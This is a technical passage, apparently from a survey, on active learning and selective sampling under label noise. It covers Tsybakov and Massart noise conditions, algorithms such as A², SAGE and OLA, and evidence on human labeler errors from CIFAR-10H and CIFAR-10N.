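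The upper bounds depend on a learner that can discard inputs. Under Tsybakov noise, Hanneke and Yang's method of finding the majority answer in each cell of similar inputs could use most of the label budget in cells where the answers are close to coin flips, because the number of labels needed grows without limit as the label margin approaches zero. The modified learner discards an input when its cell exceeds a query cutoff. This cutoff becomes stricter as the data set grows, so the remaining inputs have progressively more reliable labels.

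The learner can safely discard these inputs because misclassifying them adds little to the excess error. Suppose κ = 2 and c = 1, and the learner ignores every input with a label margin of 0.1 or less. Those inputs make up at most 10% of the total, so misclassifying all of them adds at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the excess error. For a target excess error of about 0.01, no cell therefore needs more than about 1/0.1² = 100 labels. In general, the learner can ignore inputs with label margins below about ε^(1−α), so a cell needs at most about 1/ε^(2−2α) labels, which gives the exponent in the bound.

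The upper bounds contain a logarithmic factor that may be raised to a power as high as four. At ε = 0.01, the fourth power of ln(1/ε) is about 450, far more than the tenfold saving at κ = 2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a saving at that target. Hanneke and Yang also expect their learner to need a very large number of unlabeled inputs, which they don't count against it.

### The Bernstein class condition

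Many proofs about Tsybakov noise use only a weaker assumption, the Bernstein class condition. Let h* be the best rule in the learner's class. The condition requires that every other rule h in the class satisfy

P(h(x) ≠ h*(x)) ≤ a·(error rate of h − error rate of h*)^α

for some constant a. A rule that is nearly as accurate as the best one must therefore agree with it on nearly all inputs.

Tsybakov's condition implies the Bernstein inequality with α = 1/κ. Suppose a rule differs from the Bayes classifier on a share p of inputs. The condition ensures that at least half of those inputs have a label margin above a level proportional to p^(1/ρ). The rule's error rate therefore exceeds the Bayes classifier's by at least a constant times p·p^(1/ρ) = p^(1+1/ρ) = p^κ. Solving for p gives the inequality.

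The Bernstein condition does not imply the Tsybakov condition, because it only concerns rules in the class. Each rule may differ from h* on only a few noisy inputs even when noisy inputs are very common overall. Hanneke and Yang note that the two conditions become equivalent if the inequality must hold for every possible classifier.

A small example with 20 inputs, each with probability 5%, illustrates the difference. The class contains the correct rule, which labels every input negative, and 20 other rules, each of which labels a different single input positive. The learner's excess error must be below 0.005. We assume that finding the correct label for an input with label margin m takes 1/m² answers from the labeler.

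Suppose first that the label margin is 0.1 on every input. The Bernstein condition holds with α = 1/2 and a = 1, since each wrong rule differs from the best one on 5% of inputs, which is less than the square root of its excess error (√0.005 ≈ 0.07). Tsybakov's condition with the matching exponent and c = 1 does not hold, because it would allow a margin this small on only two of the 20 inputs. A mistake on any input adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the excess error, so the learner has to determine the better label for all 20, which takes 2,000 labels at 100 per input.

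Now suppose that the label margins are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on up to 1, which satisfies Tsybakov's condition. The learner can skip the noisiest input, because a wrong prediction there adds only 0.0025 to the error rate. The next three inputs take 100, 44 and 25 answers, and the total for all inputs is about 240. Random labeling still needs about 2,000, because it spreads labels evenly over the inputs and has to collect 100 answers on the input with a label margin of 0.10.

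Hanneke and Yang prove a general version of this result. A passive learner needs the same number of labels under the Tsybakov and Bernstein conditions, up to a logarithmic factor, but for an active learner the numbers can differ greatly. If the class has an infinite star number, an active learner under the Bernstein condition may need about 1/ε^(2−α) labels, which is the passive rate, so choosing queries may save no more than a constant or logarithmic factor. An analysis that uses only the Bernstein condition can therefore miss much of the label savings possible under Tsybakov's condition.

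### When nobody knows the exponent

Castro and Nowak's algorithm must be given κ and μ, which it uses to set the grid spacing and the size of its updates. The spacing matters little in practice, but a badly scaled update can slow the learner down. A human labeler's κ and μ are unknown in advance, and estimating them would require labels for the most uncertain inputs, so an algorithm that doesn't need these parameters is much more useful.

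Balcan and colleagues had already proposed a suitable algorithm, A², which requires no assumptions about the noise. Like Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's algorithm, it queries inputs on which its candidate rules disagree, but it drops a rule only when confidence bounds show that another rule is better. Hanneke (2011) proved in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* that A² achieves the active rate n^(−κ/(2κ−2)), up to logarithmic factors, without needing κ as an input. At κ = 1, the error falls nearly exponentially, as expected under Massart noise.

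A² adapts because the noise controls how fast the candidates converge. Rules with an excess error of at most ε can differ from one another on only about ε^(1/κ) of the inputs. As A² eliminates the worse rules, the region of disagreement shrinks at a rate set by κ, and the queries concentrate there. The result requires a finite disagreement coefficient, which measures the size of the region where a set of nearby rules can disagree, relative to how much each one differs from a central rule. The coefficient is 2 for thresholds with uniform inputs. For an interval of width w, it is the larger of 1/w and 4, so narrow intervals are harder for A² as well.

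For halfspaces through the origin, the coefficient grows roughly as √d when inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, which makes Hanneke's bounds looser in high dimensions. Wang and Singh (2016), in *Noise-adaptive Margin-based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition*, avoid this factor with a simpler method:

1. Divide the label budget n equally among (log₂ n)/2 rounds. A budget of 1,024 labels gives five rounds of about 200.
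2. In each round after the first, query only inputs within a narrow band around the current boundary.
3. Choose the halfspace that contradicts the fewest of the round's labels, among those within a certain angle of the current one.
4. Shrink the band and the permitted angle by a fixed factor, and start the next round.

None of these steps depends on κ or μ. The permitted angle may shrink too quickly and exclude the Bayes classifier, but Wang and Singh show that this does little harm. In the early rounds, the Bayes classifier stays within the permitted angle and the learner makes normal progress. If a later round excludes it, the remaining rounds can move the boundary so little that the excess error they add is at most the bound on the excess error at that point.

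The resulting excess error is about (d/n)^(κ/(2κ−2)), up to logarithmic factors. (Wang and Singh's α is 1 − 1/κ, so it increases with the noise, unlike Hanneke and Yang's.) Wang and Singh prove that no learner can beat this rate in the worst case, even when the inputs are uniform and the learner can request labels for inputs it makes up. Membership queries therefore don't improve the exponent for these halfspaces, although they do for the general halfspaces of the previous section.

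The shrinking factor in Wang and Singh's learner determines the smallest κ it can handle. If each round cuts the angle to a quarter of its previous size, the guarantee starts at κ = 1.5. A faster reduction covers smaller values but worsens the constant. No setting covers κ = 1, so the learner does not achieve the exponential rate under Massart noise. It also works with a fixed label budget. Wang and Singh left open whether a learner that needs no tuning could instead start from a target error and stop once it reaches that error.

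As under Massart noise, the minimization in step 3 is computationally intractable in general. Yinan Li and Chicheng Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise*, instead minimize a smooth nonconvex function, which takes only polynomial time. Their guarantee requires κ below 3, and at κ = 2 its bound on the number of labels grows as the tenth power of 1/ε. Learners that ignore running time need only the first power. Polynomial-time learning is therefore possible under this kind of noise, but the proven bound is far too high to show that it takes fewer labels than random labeling.

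### Smooth label probabilities instead of a class of rules

All of these results assume that the learner's class contains the Bayes classifier or, under the Bernstein condition, at least a best rule to measure the learner against. A nonparametric learner has no such class and assumes only that similar inputs have similar label probabilities, so the boundary may take almost any shape.

Locatelli, Carpentier and Kpotufe (2017), in *Adaptivity to Noise Parameters in Nonparametric Active Learning*, combine this assumption with Tsybakov's condition. They measure smoothness by an exponent, here called σ. For σ up to 1, the label probabilities of two inputs may differ by at most a constant times their distance raised to the power σ. With d features and inputs spread almost evenly over a cube, the excess error falls at these rates:

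- with chosen labels, n^(−σ(ρ+1)/(2σ + max(d − σρ, 0)))
- with random labels, n^(−σ(ρ+1)/(2σ + d))

With one feature, σ = 1 and ρ = 1, the excess error falls as n^(−1) with chosen labels and n^(−2/3) with random ones, the same rates as for a threshold with κ = 2. If constants are ignored, reaching an excess error of 0.01 then takes 100 chosen labels or 1,000 random ones. With five features and the same σ and ρ, it takes a million chosen labels or ten million random ones.

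In both cases, choosing which inputs to label reduces the number of labels needed tenfold. As long as σρ is at most d, the saving is a factor of 1/ε^(1/κ), the same as for thresholds. The exponent ρ therefore determines what share of the labels a learner can save, and the number of features largely determines whether it can obtain the rest. If the inputs can have any distribution, both methods need more labels, but the ratio between their label counts stays the same.

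Locatelli and colleagues also give an algorithm that doesn't require either exponent as input. It tries increasing guesses for σ, labels only the regions it can classify with confidence under each guess, and keeps all earlier labels. This order works because a very smooth function also satisfies weaker smoothness requirements. Guesses that are too low only make the labeling more cautious, and the important regions are already labeled by the time a guess is too high. The algorithm then adapts to an unknown ρ without any additional steps.

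The algorithm splits its label budget equally among roughly (log n)³ guesses. With natural logarithms rounded down, a million labels would be split among 2,197 guesses, or about 455 labels each. The split affects the rate only by logarithmic factors, but a project with a few thousand human labels could not run the algorithm as written.

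## Margin assumptions when inputs arrive as a stream

In the results so far, a learner could skip any input without penalty and was judged only on its final rule. A spam filter, however, must label every email as it arrives, whether or not it queries a person for the correct label. Spammers may also write their next email in response to how the filter treated the last one.

Online selective sampling therefore scores the learner's prediction on each of T inputs, including those it queries. The learner's regret is its expected number of mistakes over all T rounds minus the Bayes classifier's. As with excess error, a prediction that differs from the Bayes classifier's adds that input's label margin to the regret. An adversary may choose the inputs, and an adaptive adversary may base each choice on all earlier rounds.

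When an adversary chooses the inputs, a condition on the label margin is not enough to guarantee low regret. Suppose the labeler in the threshold problem never errs and θ* is uniformly random. The adversary sends 0.5, then the midpoint of the half that contains θ*, and so on. Given the earlier labels, each new label is equally likely to be either class, so the learner mispredicts about half the inputs even if it queries all of them. The Bayes classifier makes no mistakes, so the regret is about T/2, even though the label margin is 1 on every input.

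These mistakes add a lot of regret because the label probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. If it rose gradually, the labels at the midpoints would soon be close to coin flips, and mispredicting them would add little regret. Methods that allow adversarial inputs therefore assume the label probability follows a model of known form with unknown parameters.

### The linear noise model

The simplest such model is

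P(positive | x) = (1 + w·x)/2,

where x is a list of d features, w is an unknown list of d weights, and both have length at most 1 as vectors. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2003), in *Learning Probabilistic Linear-Threshold Classifiers via Selective Sampling*, gave an early treatment, and the model became standard in later work on streams.

The label margin is |w·x|. If w has length 1, this is also the distance from x to the boundary, so the two meanings of "margin" are the same. The labeler answers "positive" 95% of the time where w·x = 0.9 and 55% of the time where it is 0.1. With many features, the labeler in this model can be very unreliable. If inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, |w·x| averages about 0.08, and the labeler gives the more probable answer only 54% of the time.

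If positive answers count as +1 and negative ones as −1, the average answer on x is exactly w·x. The learner can therefore estimate w by linear regression, and even answers far from the boundary help locate it. For example, the one-dimensional labeler with η(x) = 1/2 + (x − θ*)/2 and θ* = 0.3 answers "positive" 80% of the time at x = 0.9. Ten thousand answers at that point are enough to estimate that rate, and hence θ*, to within about 0.01. A perfect labeler would answer "positive" every time, which would show only that θ* is no higher than 0.9. *Statistical Active Learning Algorithms for Noise Tolerance and Differential Privacy* (2013) accordingly describes linear noise as making the problem easier for active sampling.

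The model also reduces the number of random labels needed. If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, this labeler's average answer is 1/2 − θ*, so n random labels locate θ* to within about 1/√n. Misplacing the threshold by a distance t adds t²/2 to the error, so the expected excess error is at most 1/(2n), and 50 random labels are enough to bring it down to 0.01. Under Tsybakov's condition alone, the corresponding rates gave about 100 chosen labels or 1,000 random ones. In this example, knowing the formula for the noise removes the advantage of choosing queries. Choosing still matters when an adversary orders the inputs, because early labels may contain no information about features that appear later.

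### Querying when the predicted margin is small

Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile (2010), in *Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling*, compute an estimate ŵ by regularized least squares and predict the sign of ŵ·x. For inputs of length 1, their learner queries in round t if

(ŵ·x)² ≤ K·ln t / N,

where N is the number of labels collected so far and K is a constant. As before, an input with label margin m takes about 1/m² answers, so N labels should be enough for margins well above 1/√N. With K = 1, a learner that has 100 labels after 1,000 rounds queries inputs with a predicted margin of up to 0.26. With 500 labels, the cutoff would be 0.12.

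They tested the rule on 20,000 Reuters news stories, averaging over the 50 most frequent topics. The rule queried only a fraction of the labels but could match two baselines that received all of them. Such results are weak support for the linear noise model, though Cavallanti and colleagues regard them as reasonable support. Each story came with a fixed set of topic tags, so the experiment could not measure how often a person would give the same answer again, or whether that frequency was linear in the features.

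They could not prove a guarantee for this rule. The learner's estimate determines which labels it collects, so the collected labels are no longer independent given their inputs, and the standard statistical bounds don't apply. They analyzed a variant that responds to a small margin by querying the next input instead of the current one. With random inputs that satisfy Tsybakov's condition with exponent ρ, and ignoring logarithms, the average regret after N queries is about

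- N^(−(1+ρ)(2+ρ)/(2(3+ρ))) for this variant
- N^(−(1+ρ)/(2+ρ)) for a learner that queries every input.

The variant has the better bound when ρ exceeds √3 − 1, or about 0.73. At ρ = 1, reaching an average regret of 0.01 takes about 460 queries with the variant and 1,000 with full labeling, ignoring constants. The 1,000 figure comes from an upper bound, and the one-dimensional example shows that full labeling can do much better. Cavallanti and colleagues also note that a learner that knew ρ could do about as well by querying at random with a suitable probability. The benefit in their theorem therefore comes from querying at the right rate rather than from choosing uncertain inputs.

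The variant also begins by labeling every input for at least 16d/λ² rounds, where d is the number of features and λ measures how much the inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. For ten features spread evenly over a sphere, λ is 1/10 and this stage lasts at least 16,000 rounds.

### Counting the small-margin rounds

Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2012), in *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers*, proved a guarantee for a learner that queries the uncertain input itself, even against an adaptive adversary. Their learner measures uncertainty separately for each direction in the feature space. It keeps a matrix A, which is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over all queried inputs, and it queries x if

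(ŵ·x)² ≤ L·xᵀA⁻¹x,

where L grows only logarithmically. For an input of length 1 that is perpendicular to every earlier query, xᵀA⁻¹x equals 1. If the learner has already queried the same input n times and nothing else, it equals 1/(n + 1). An adversary who switches to an unfamiliar kind of input therefore triggers new queries.

The constants in L are large. If the permitted failure probability δ is 0.05, a learner that received the same input every round and always got the same answer would query it about 340 times before skipping it.

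The adversary can still send inputs on which the labeler is almost guessing. No learner can prevent this, so the guarantee depends on how often it happens. For any ε > 0, let T_ε be the number of rounds in which the label margin is at most ε. Dekel and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ ε·T_ε + O((d·log T + log(T/δ))/ε)

queries ≤ T_ε + O(d²·log²(T/δ)/ε²).

Both bounds hold for every ε, so each can be evaluated at the ε that makes it tightest, and the learner doesn't need to know that value. For random inputs under Tsybakov's condition, average regret falls as N^(−(ρ+1)/2), up to logarithms, the same rate that Castro and Nowak's threshold learner achieves with chosen queries.

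### SAGE, step by step

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach to nonlinear models. Its algorithm, SAGE, assumes that P(positive | x) = (1 + f*(x))/2 for some function f* in a given class F. The label margin is |f*(x)|, and the linear model is the case f*(x) = w·x.

SAGE relies on an online regression oracle, a procedure that predicts each answer numerically and updates its prediction function after each label. The regression regret, written Reg, limits how far its total squared error can exceed that of the best function in F. It is at most about log|F| for a finite class and d·log T for linear functions. With two labels, SAGE works as follows:

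1. Set an error allowance Ψ, which is a multiple of Reg plus a logarithmic term, and get an initial function f₁ from the oracle.
2. When xₜ arrives, predict "positive" if fₜ(xₜ) is above zero and "negative" otherwise.
3. Find every function f in F that has stayed close to the oracle's predictions, meaning that the sum of (f(x_s) − f_s(x_s))² over the earlier queried rounds s is at most Ψ.
4. Compute the confidence width Δₜ, the largest value of |f(xₜ) − fₜ(xₜ)| among those functions.
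5. Query the label if |fₜ(xₜ)| ≤ Δₜ.
6. After a query, pass the answer to the oracle and get fₜ₊₁. Otherwise keep fₜ.

Suppose fₜ(xₜ) is 0.3, which corresponds to a 65% chance of "positive". If the width is 0.1, the true value lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so "positive" is the more probable answer and SAGE doesn't query the label. If the width is 0.4, the true value could be as low as −0.1, so SAGE queries the label.

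The proof shows that, with high probability, f* passes the test in step 3 in every round. When it does, f*(xₜ) lies within Δₜ of the estimate, so whenever SAGE skips a query, its prediction matches the Bayes classifier's. All of the regret then comes from rounds in which SAGE queries.

To bound the regret, choose any ε. Each round with a label margin of at most ε adds at most ε, for a total of at most ε·T_ε. In any other round, a wrong prediction means that fₜ(xₜ) and f*(xₜ) have opposite signs, so the estimation error is at least as large as the margin and therefore exceeds ε. The cost of that round is at most the squared estimation error divided by ε. Squared errors over the queried rounds add up to about Reg, which gives

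regret ≲ ε·T_ε + Reg/ε.

For the query bound, assume that SAGE queries all T_ε small-margin rounds. It queries another round only if the confidence width exceeds ε/2, because the margin is at most |fₜ(xₜ)| + Δₜ, and hence at most 2Δₜ. Wide intervals become rare as labels accumulate, and

queries ≲ T_ε + Reg·E/ε².

The complexity factor E is the eluder dimension. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, some function nearly matches f* on all the earlier inputs but differs from it on that one. For linear functions, Reg and E are both about d, ignoring logarithmic factors, which gives the d²/ε² in the bound of Dekel and colleagues.

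Suppose T = 10,000, ε = 0.2, Reg = 10 and E = 4. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the second term of the query bound is 10 × 4/0.04 = 1,000.

| Rounds with a label margin of at most 0.2 | Query bound | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 3,000 | 4,000 | 650 |

Both rows have the same learner, model class and number of inputs. The labeler's uncertainty on 2,500 more inputs adds 2,500 queries. The counts would be higher in practice because, with the published constants and δ = 0.05, Ψ is about 1,000, and the test in step 3 can't exclude any function until SAGE has made at least 250 queries.

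The eluder dimension appears in the query bound but not in the regret bound, so a complicated class can require many queries without making the predictions worse. Sekhari and colleagues show that some of these extra queries are unavoidable. They construct a class of √T functions for which any learner that makes fewer than √T queries can have regret of at least √T, even when the label margin is never small. Their lower bound uses a version of the star number, which also limits how much a learner can reduce its queries under Massart noise.

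People often approve or reject a suggested label instead of supplying one. Sekhari and colleagues also analyze this kind of feedback, and their query bound for it contains a term of k·Reg³·E²/ε², where k is the number of possible labels. With ten labels and the values above, this term exceeds 10,000 for every possible ε, so the theorem does not guarantee any saving. Their algorithm RAVIOLI adapts SAGE to imitation learning, where a person demonstrates actions.

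### Bounding T_ε for random inputs

The number of small-margin rounds depends on which inputs arrive. If a moderation system forwards only borderline posts to the learner, nearly every round may have a small margin, and the query bound is then no better than labeling every post.

For random inputs, Tsybakov's condition limits the expected value of T_ε to c·ε^ρ·T. With c = 1 and the earlier values of T, Reg and E, the query bound becomes 10,000·ε^ρ + 40/ε². The table shows the value of ε that minimizes this bound.

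| ρ | Best ε | Small-margin rounds | Other queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.19 | 4,400 | 1,100 | 5,500 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 630 | 630 | 1,260 |

In general, over T inputs, the number of queries grows as T^(2/(ρ+2)) and the regret as T^(1/(ρ+2)). If a stream of 10,000 inputs takes 3,000 queries, then at ρ = 1 a stream of 10 million would take about 300,000, so the share of inputs that need a label falls from 30% to 3%. For random inputs, Sekhari and colleagues also give a version of SAGE that replaces the eluder dimension with a form of the disagreement coefficient, which can be much smaller.

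Under Massart noise, T_ε is zero for any ε below the smallest label margin. With a flip rate of up to 0.4, that margin is 0.2 and the bound is about 1,000 queries. With a flip rate of up to 0.2, the bound is about 110 queries. Neither bound grows with T, except logarithmically. Zhu's regression-based learner has constant label complexity under Massart noise when the eluder dimension is finite, so the number of labels it needs doesn't depend on the target error. Once the learner has estimated every label probability accurately enough to determine which side of 1/2 it is on, more labels can't improve its predictions.

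*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) studies a related problem in which the learner must keep its overall misclassification rate under a limit, with high probability throughout the stream, while making as few queries as possible.

### A stream method without a noise model

When the inputs are random, a learner does not need a formula for the label probability. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (Huang, Salgia and Zhao, 2019) assumes only that the Bayes classifier is in the learner's class and that Tsybakov's condition holds in its weaker Bernstein form.

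Like A², Huang and colleagues' algorithm, OLA, queries an input only if its candidate rules disagree about it. Otherwise it uses the label they all predict. After every M queries, it uses those M labels to narrow the set of candidates. The number of queries grows as T^(2/(ρ+2)), the same exponent as SAGE's. Huang and colleagues prove that no learner with bounded regret can improve that exponent in general.

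OLA's expected regret is at most 1/2, however long the stream. With probability at least 1 − 1/(2T), where T is the number of inputs, OLA never discards the Bayes classifier, so every prediction the candidates agree on matches the Bayes classifier's. If OLA does discard it, the regret is at most T, so this case adds at most T × 1/(2T) = 1/2 to the expected regret.

SAGE's regret bound grows with T, but comparing it with Huang and colleagues' bound is misleading because they count mistakes only in rounds without a query. In those rounds, SAGE also matches the Bayes classifier with high probability. Huang and colleagues' measure suits a system that uses the person's answer whenever it asks for one, while the measure Sekhari and colleagues use suits a system that must act before the answer arrives.

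OLA's proof also requires very large batches. For the one-dimensional labeler whose label margin equals the distance from the threshold, M would have to be almost 90 million when T is 10,000, so the algorithm would query every input. OLA nevertheless outperformed earlier margin-based and disagreement-based methods in simulations, so the proof probably requires larger batches than the algorithm needs in practice. Setting M requires knowing the noise exponent, which SAGE does not require.

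A variant called RW-OLA can recover after wrongly eliminating the best rule. Before narrowing its set of candidate rules further, it collects new labels to check whether the best rule is still in the set. If the check fails, it returns to the previous, larger set. Under Massart noise, this reduces the number of queries from about log² T to about log T.

### What the model requires of a labeler

A labeler can satisfy Massart's condition and still violate the linear noise model. Suppose the correct threshold θ* is 0.3, the learner's class contains it, and the labeler is right 80% of the time on every input. The label margin is then 0.6 everywhere, but the labeler's average answer jumps from −0.6 to 0.6 at the threshold, which a straight line can't match. If inputs are uniform, a line fitted by least squares to the labels of randomly chosen inputs crosses zero at about 0.34, and more labels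 don't move the crossing to 0.3.

SAGE can accommodate this labeler if F contains the right step function. In general, though, F must contain the function that gives the labeler's probability of answering "positive" on every input, including easy inputs far from the boundary. A margin condition allows any probabilities as long as few are close to 1/2. For example, if a labeler becomes careless on easy inputs and their accuracy there falls from 99% to 80%, they may still satisfy the same margin condition but no longer fit the model.

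A larger class covers more kinds of labelers but can require more queries. For a finite class, Reg is at most about log|F| and the eluder dimension is at most |F| − 1. With 100 candidate functions and ε = 0.2, the second term of the query bound could reach 4.6 × 99/0.04, or about 11,400, more than the 10,000 inputs in the stream. Cavallanti and colleagues point out that kernels, which replace w·x with a nonlinear function, can approximate any continuous label probability. Dekel and colleagues' bounds then replace d with a quantity that can be much larger and depends on how widely the inputs vary under the kernel.

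These methods also keep the earlier assumption that an input's label probability never changes. The labeler therefore cannot react to earlier answers, although an adaptive adversary choosing the inputs can react to every one of them.

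## Do people err mostly on inputs near the boundary?

The first premise of the argument is that on most inputs one answer is clearly more likely than the other. Massart's condition requires this of every input, while Tsybakov's allows exceptions, which the threshold results place close to the boundary. People seem to behave this way. For example, a teacher hesitates over an essay that almost passes, but not over a blank page. A simple model of perception turns this intuition into a value for the exponent κ, and datasets in which many people labeled the same items can test parts of it.

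### A sharp rule and a blurred percept

Suppose a labeler has to say whether a gray patch is brighter than a fixed standard θ. The labeler's rule is sharp, but their perception of the brightness x is not. Each time they look, they perceive x plus a random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and they answer "positive" if the result is at least θ. The label probability is then

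η(x) = Φ((x − θ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, calls a curve of this kind a psychometric function.

With σ = 0.1, the labeler is right 99.9% of the time at a distance of 0.3 from the threshold, 84% of the time at 0.1 and 54% of the time at 0.01. Near the threshold the curve is almost a straight line with a slope of about 0.4/σ, so

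|η(x) − 1/2| ≈ 0.4·|x − θ|/σ.

This is Castro and Nowak's condition with κ = 2. For κ = 1, the curve must jump at θ, and any blur removes the jump. Any perceptual error, normal or not, also gives κ = 2 if its median is zero and its density at zero is finite and positive, because the curve's slope at the threshold equals that density.

So even with chosen queries, the error falls polynomially, not exponentially. The labels a selective sampler collects are also wrong much more often than average. If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the threshold θ is 0.5, this labeler errs on 8% of all inputs but on about 40% of those within 0.05 of θ. Anyone who measured the labeler's error rate on a random sample would badly underestimate the noise in the labels they later requested.

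Ramdas, Póczos and colleagues (2018) study nearly the same mechanism in *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise*. Their learner requests a label for one input, but the labeler answers for another, shifted by a random amount between −σ and σ. In the simplest case, the label probability would jump at the threshold without the shift, so the labeler would satisfy Massart's condition. The shift makes the probability rise linearly across a band of width 2σ instead, which increases κ from 1 to 2.

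Ignoring constants and logarithms, n chosen labels then locate the threshold to within about σ/√n, and n random labels to within about √(σ/n). With chosen labels, the remaining error shrinks exponentially only while it is larger than the blur. If σ = 0.01, a search gets to within about 0.01 almost as fast as it would without blur. Getting to 0.001 then takes about 100 chosen labels, and getting to 0.0001 takes about 10,000.

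Random labeling needs about 10,000 and 1,000,000 labels for the same two targets. Choosing queries therefore saves a factor of 100, or 1/σ, in both cases, whereas under Tsybakov's condition alone the saving would keep growing as the target shrinks. The saving stays constant here because the learner knows the width of the blur and knows that the curve is symmetric around the threshold. Random labels from anywhere in the band then help to locate the threshold, much as distant labels help under the linear noise model. Choosing queries still helps when the perceptual curve is well understood, but the advantage is bounded.

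Blur can also help when a labeler's accuracy would otherwise rise very slowly away from the threshold, for example with κ = 4, because averaging over nearby inputs makes the curve roughly linear where it crosses 1/2. Ramdas and colleagues need the symmetry here too, because without it the blurred curve may cross 1/2 at a different point from the original, and the learner would find the wrong threshold.

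The argument from perception fixes κ in the condition on distance, but Tsybakov's exponent ρ also depends on where the inputs lie. With uniform inputs, κ = 2 corresponds to ρ = 1. But a person sorting photographs of cats and dogs sees few animals that look halfway between the two. If the density of inputs is proportional to their distance from the boundary, ρ rises to 2. If σ is 0.1 and no input lies within 0.1 of the threshold, the flip rate never exceeds 16%, so Massart's condition holds. A stream of borderline cases lowers ρ.

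### Slips on easy inputs

Blur alone predicts almost no errors far from the boundary, yet people also press the wrong key or stop paying attention. Models of perception usually handle this with a lapse rate λ, the probability that the labeler answers at random without regard to the input. If lapses favor neither label, the curve becomes

η(x) = λ/2 + (1 − λ)·Φ((x − θ)/σ).

The labeler now errs at least λ/2 of the time, even on the easiest inputs, and every label margin shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ.

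Lapses have little effect on Tsybakov's condition, because it limits only the share of inputs whose margins are close to zero. With λ = 0.1, the largest margin falls from 1 to 0.9. The exponent ρ stays the same, and at ρ = 1 the constant c rises by about 11%. Massart's condition holds with β = λ/2 if there are only lapses, but fails if there is also blur and inputs occur arbitrarily close to the threshold. Plain binary search tolerates neither lapses nor blur, and SAGE needs a class of functions that includes the flattened curve.

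Lapses that favor one label are a little worse, because they move the point where η crosses 1/2. If the labeler presses "positive" whenever attention fails, a 10% lapse rate shifts that point by about 0.14σ.

Even when harder inputs always get noisier labels, most errors can fall on easy inputs, because there may be far more easy inputs than hard ones. In the table, inputs are uniformly distributed with the threshold in the middle, and an input counts as easy if it is more than 2σ from the threshold.

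| Blur σ | Lapse rate λ | Errors among all labels | Share of errors on easy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 8% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 12% | 26% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 6% | 72% |

Whether people err mostly near the boundary therefore depends on how the lapse rate compares with the width of the blur, and neither number comes from theory.

### Repeated labels for images

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as cat, dog, truck and ship. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 human judgments of its 10,000 test images, about 51 per image, in a dataset called CIFAR-10H. After practicing, each participant categorized 200 images, with an obvious image every 20 trials as an attention check. Peterson and colleagues excluded 14 of the 2,571 participants for failing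 too many checks. The images are not typical of labeling work. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree and because it contains images close to the category boundaries.

Even so, people were usually right. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (Gu, Masotto and colleagues, 2021) puts the error rate in CIFAR-10H at about 4.8%.

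The errors depend on the particular image, not just its category. Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on either each image's own distribution of human answers or the average distribution for its category. They then used cross-entropy to measure how closely the predictions matched people's answers on held-out images, with lower values meaning a closer match. For the VGG network, cross-entropy was 0.42 with the category averages and 0.34 with the individual distributions. Training on individual distributions would not have improved the predictions if people confused all cats with dogs equally often.

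Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, created CIFAR-10N by having three different workers label each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern. The three sets of labels have error rates of 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6%, measured against CIFAR-10's own labels. Taking the majority label for each image, with ties broken at random, lowers the error rate to 9.0%.

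These error rates are almost four times as high as in CIFAR-10H, although the categories are the same and there is no obvious reason for the training images to be much harder. The two projects differed in how they trained, checked and paid workers. CIFAR-10H paid about 0.75 cents per image, while CIFAR-10N paid a base rate of 0.3 cents plus bonuses for people who did a lot of work. Neither project isolates the cause, but much of the noise in CIFAR-10N probably comes from the labeling process more than from closeness to a boundary.

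The rates also limit how concentrated the errors can be. At least one of the three labels is wrong on 40.2% of the images. If the labels on an image are independent and equally likely to be wrong, this figure and the average error rate of 17.7% imply that at least two-thirds of the images carry some chance of error. In the most concentrated case, one-third of the images would never receive a wrong label, and each label on the rest would have a 26% chance of being wrong. If errors were confined to a small set of ambiguous images, the same image would have received more than one wrong label far more often.

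The three workers agreed on 60.3% of the images and were all correct on 59.8%, so all three gave the same wrong label on about 240 images, or 0.5%.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether errors within a true category depend on the image. They used a network's internal features to divide each category into five clusters of similar images, and estimated how often people gave each wrong label within each cluster. They then generated artificial errors that depended only on the category and had the same average rates. The human errors varied far more between clusters, and a statistical test rejected category-only noise with p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. That p-value overstates the evidence, because they repeated the comparison ten times on altered copies of the images with the same human labels, so the repetitions weren't independent. The result also shows only that some kinds of cat photograph get worse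 labels than others, not that those photographs lie near a boundary.

The pattern of confusions is more direct evidence on that point. Workers mixed up trucks and automobiles 25 to 30% of the time, and they often confused animals with one another. The other wrong labels were spread thinly and roughly evenly over the remaining categories, as lapses would produce. Human noise in CIFAR-10N therefore looks like a mixture of confusion between similar categories and occasional random slips.

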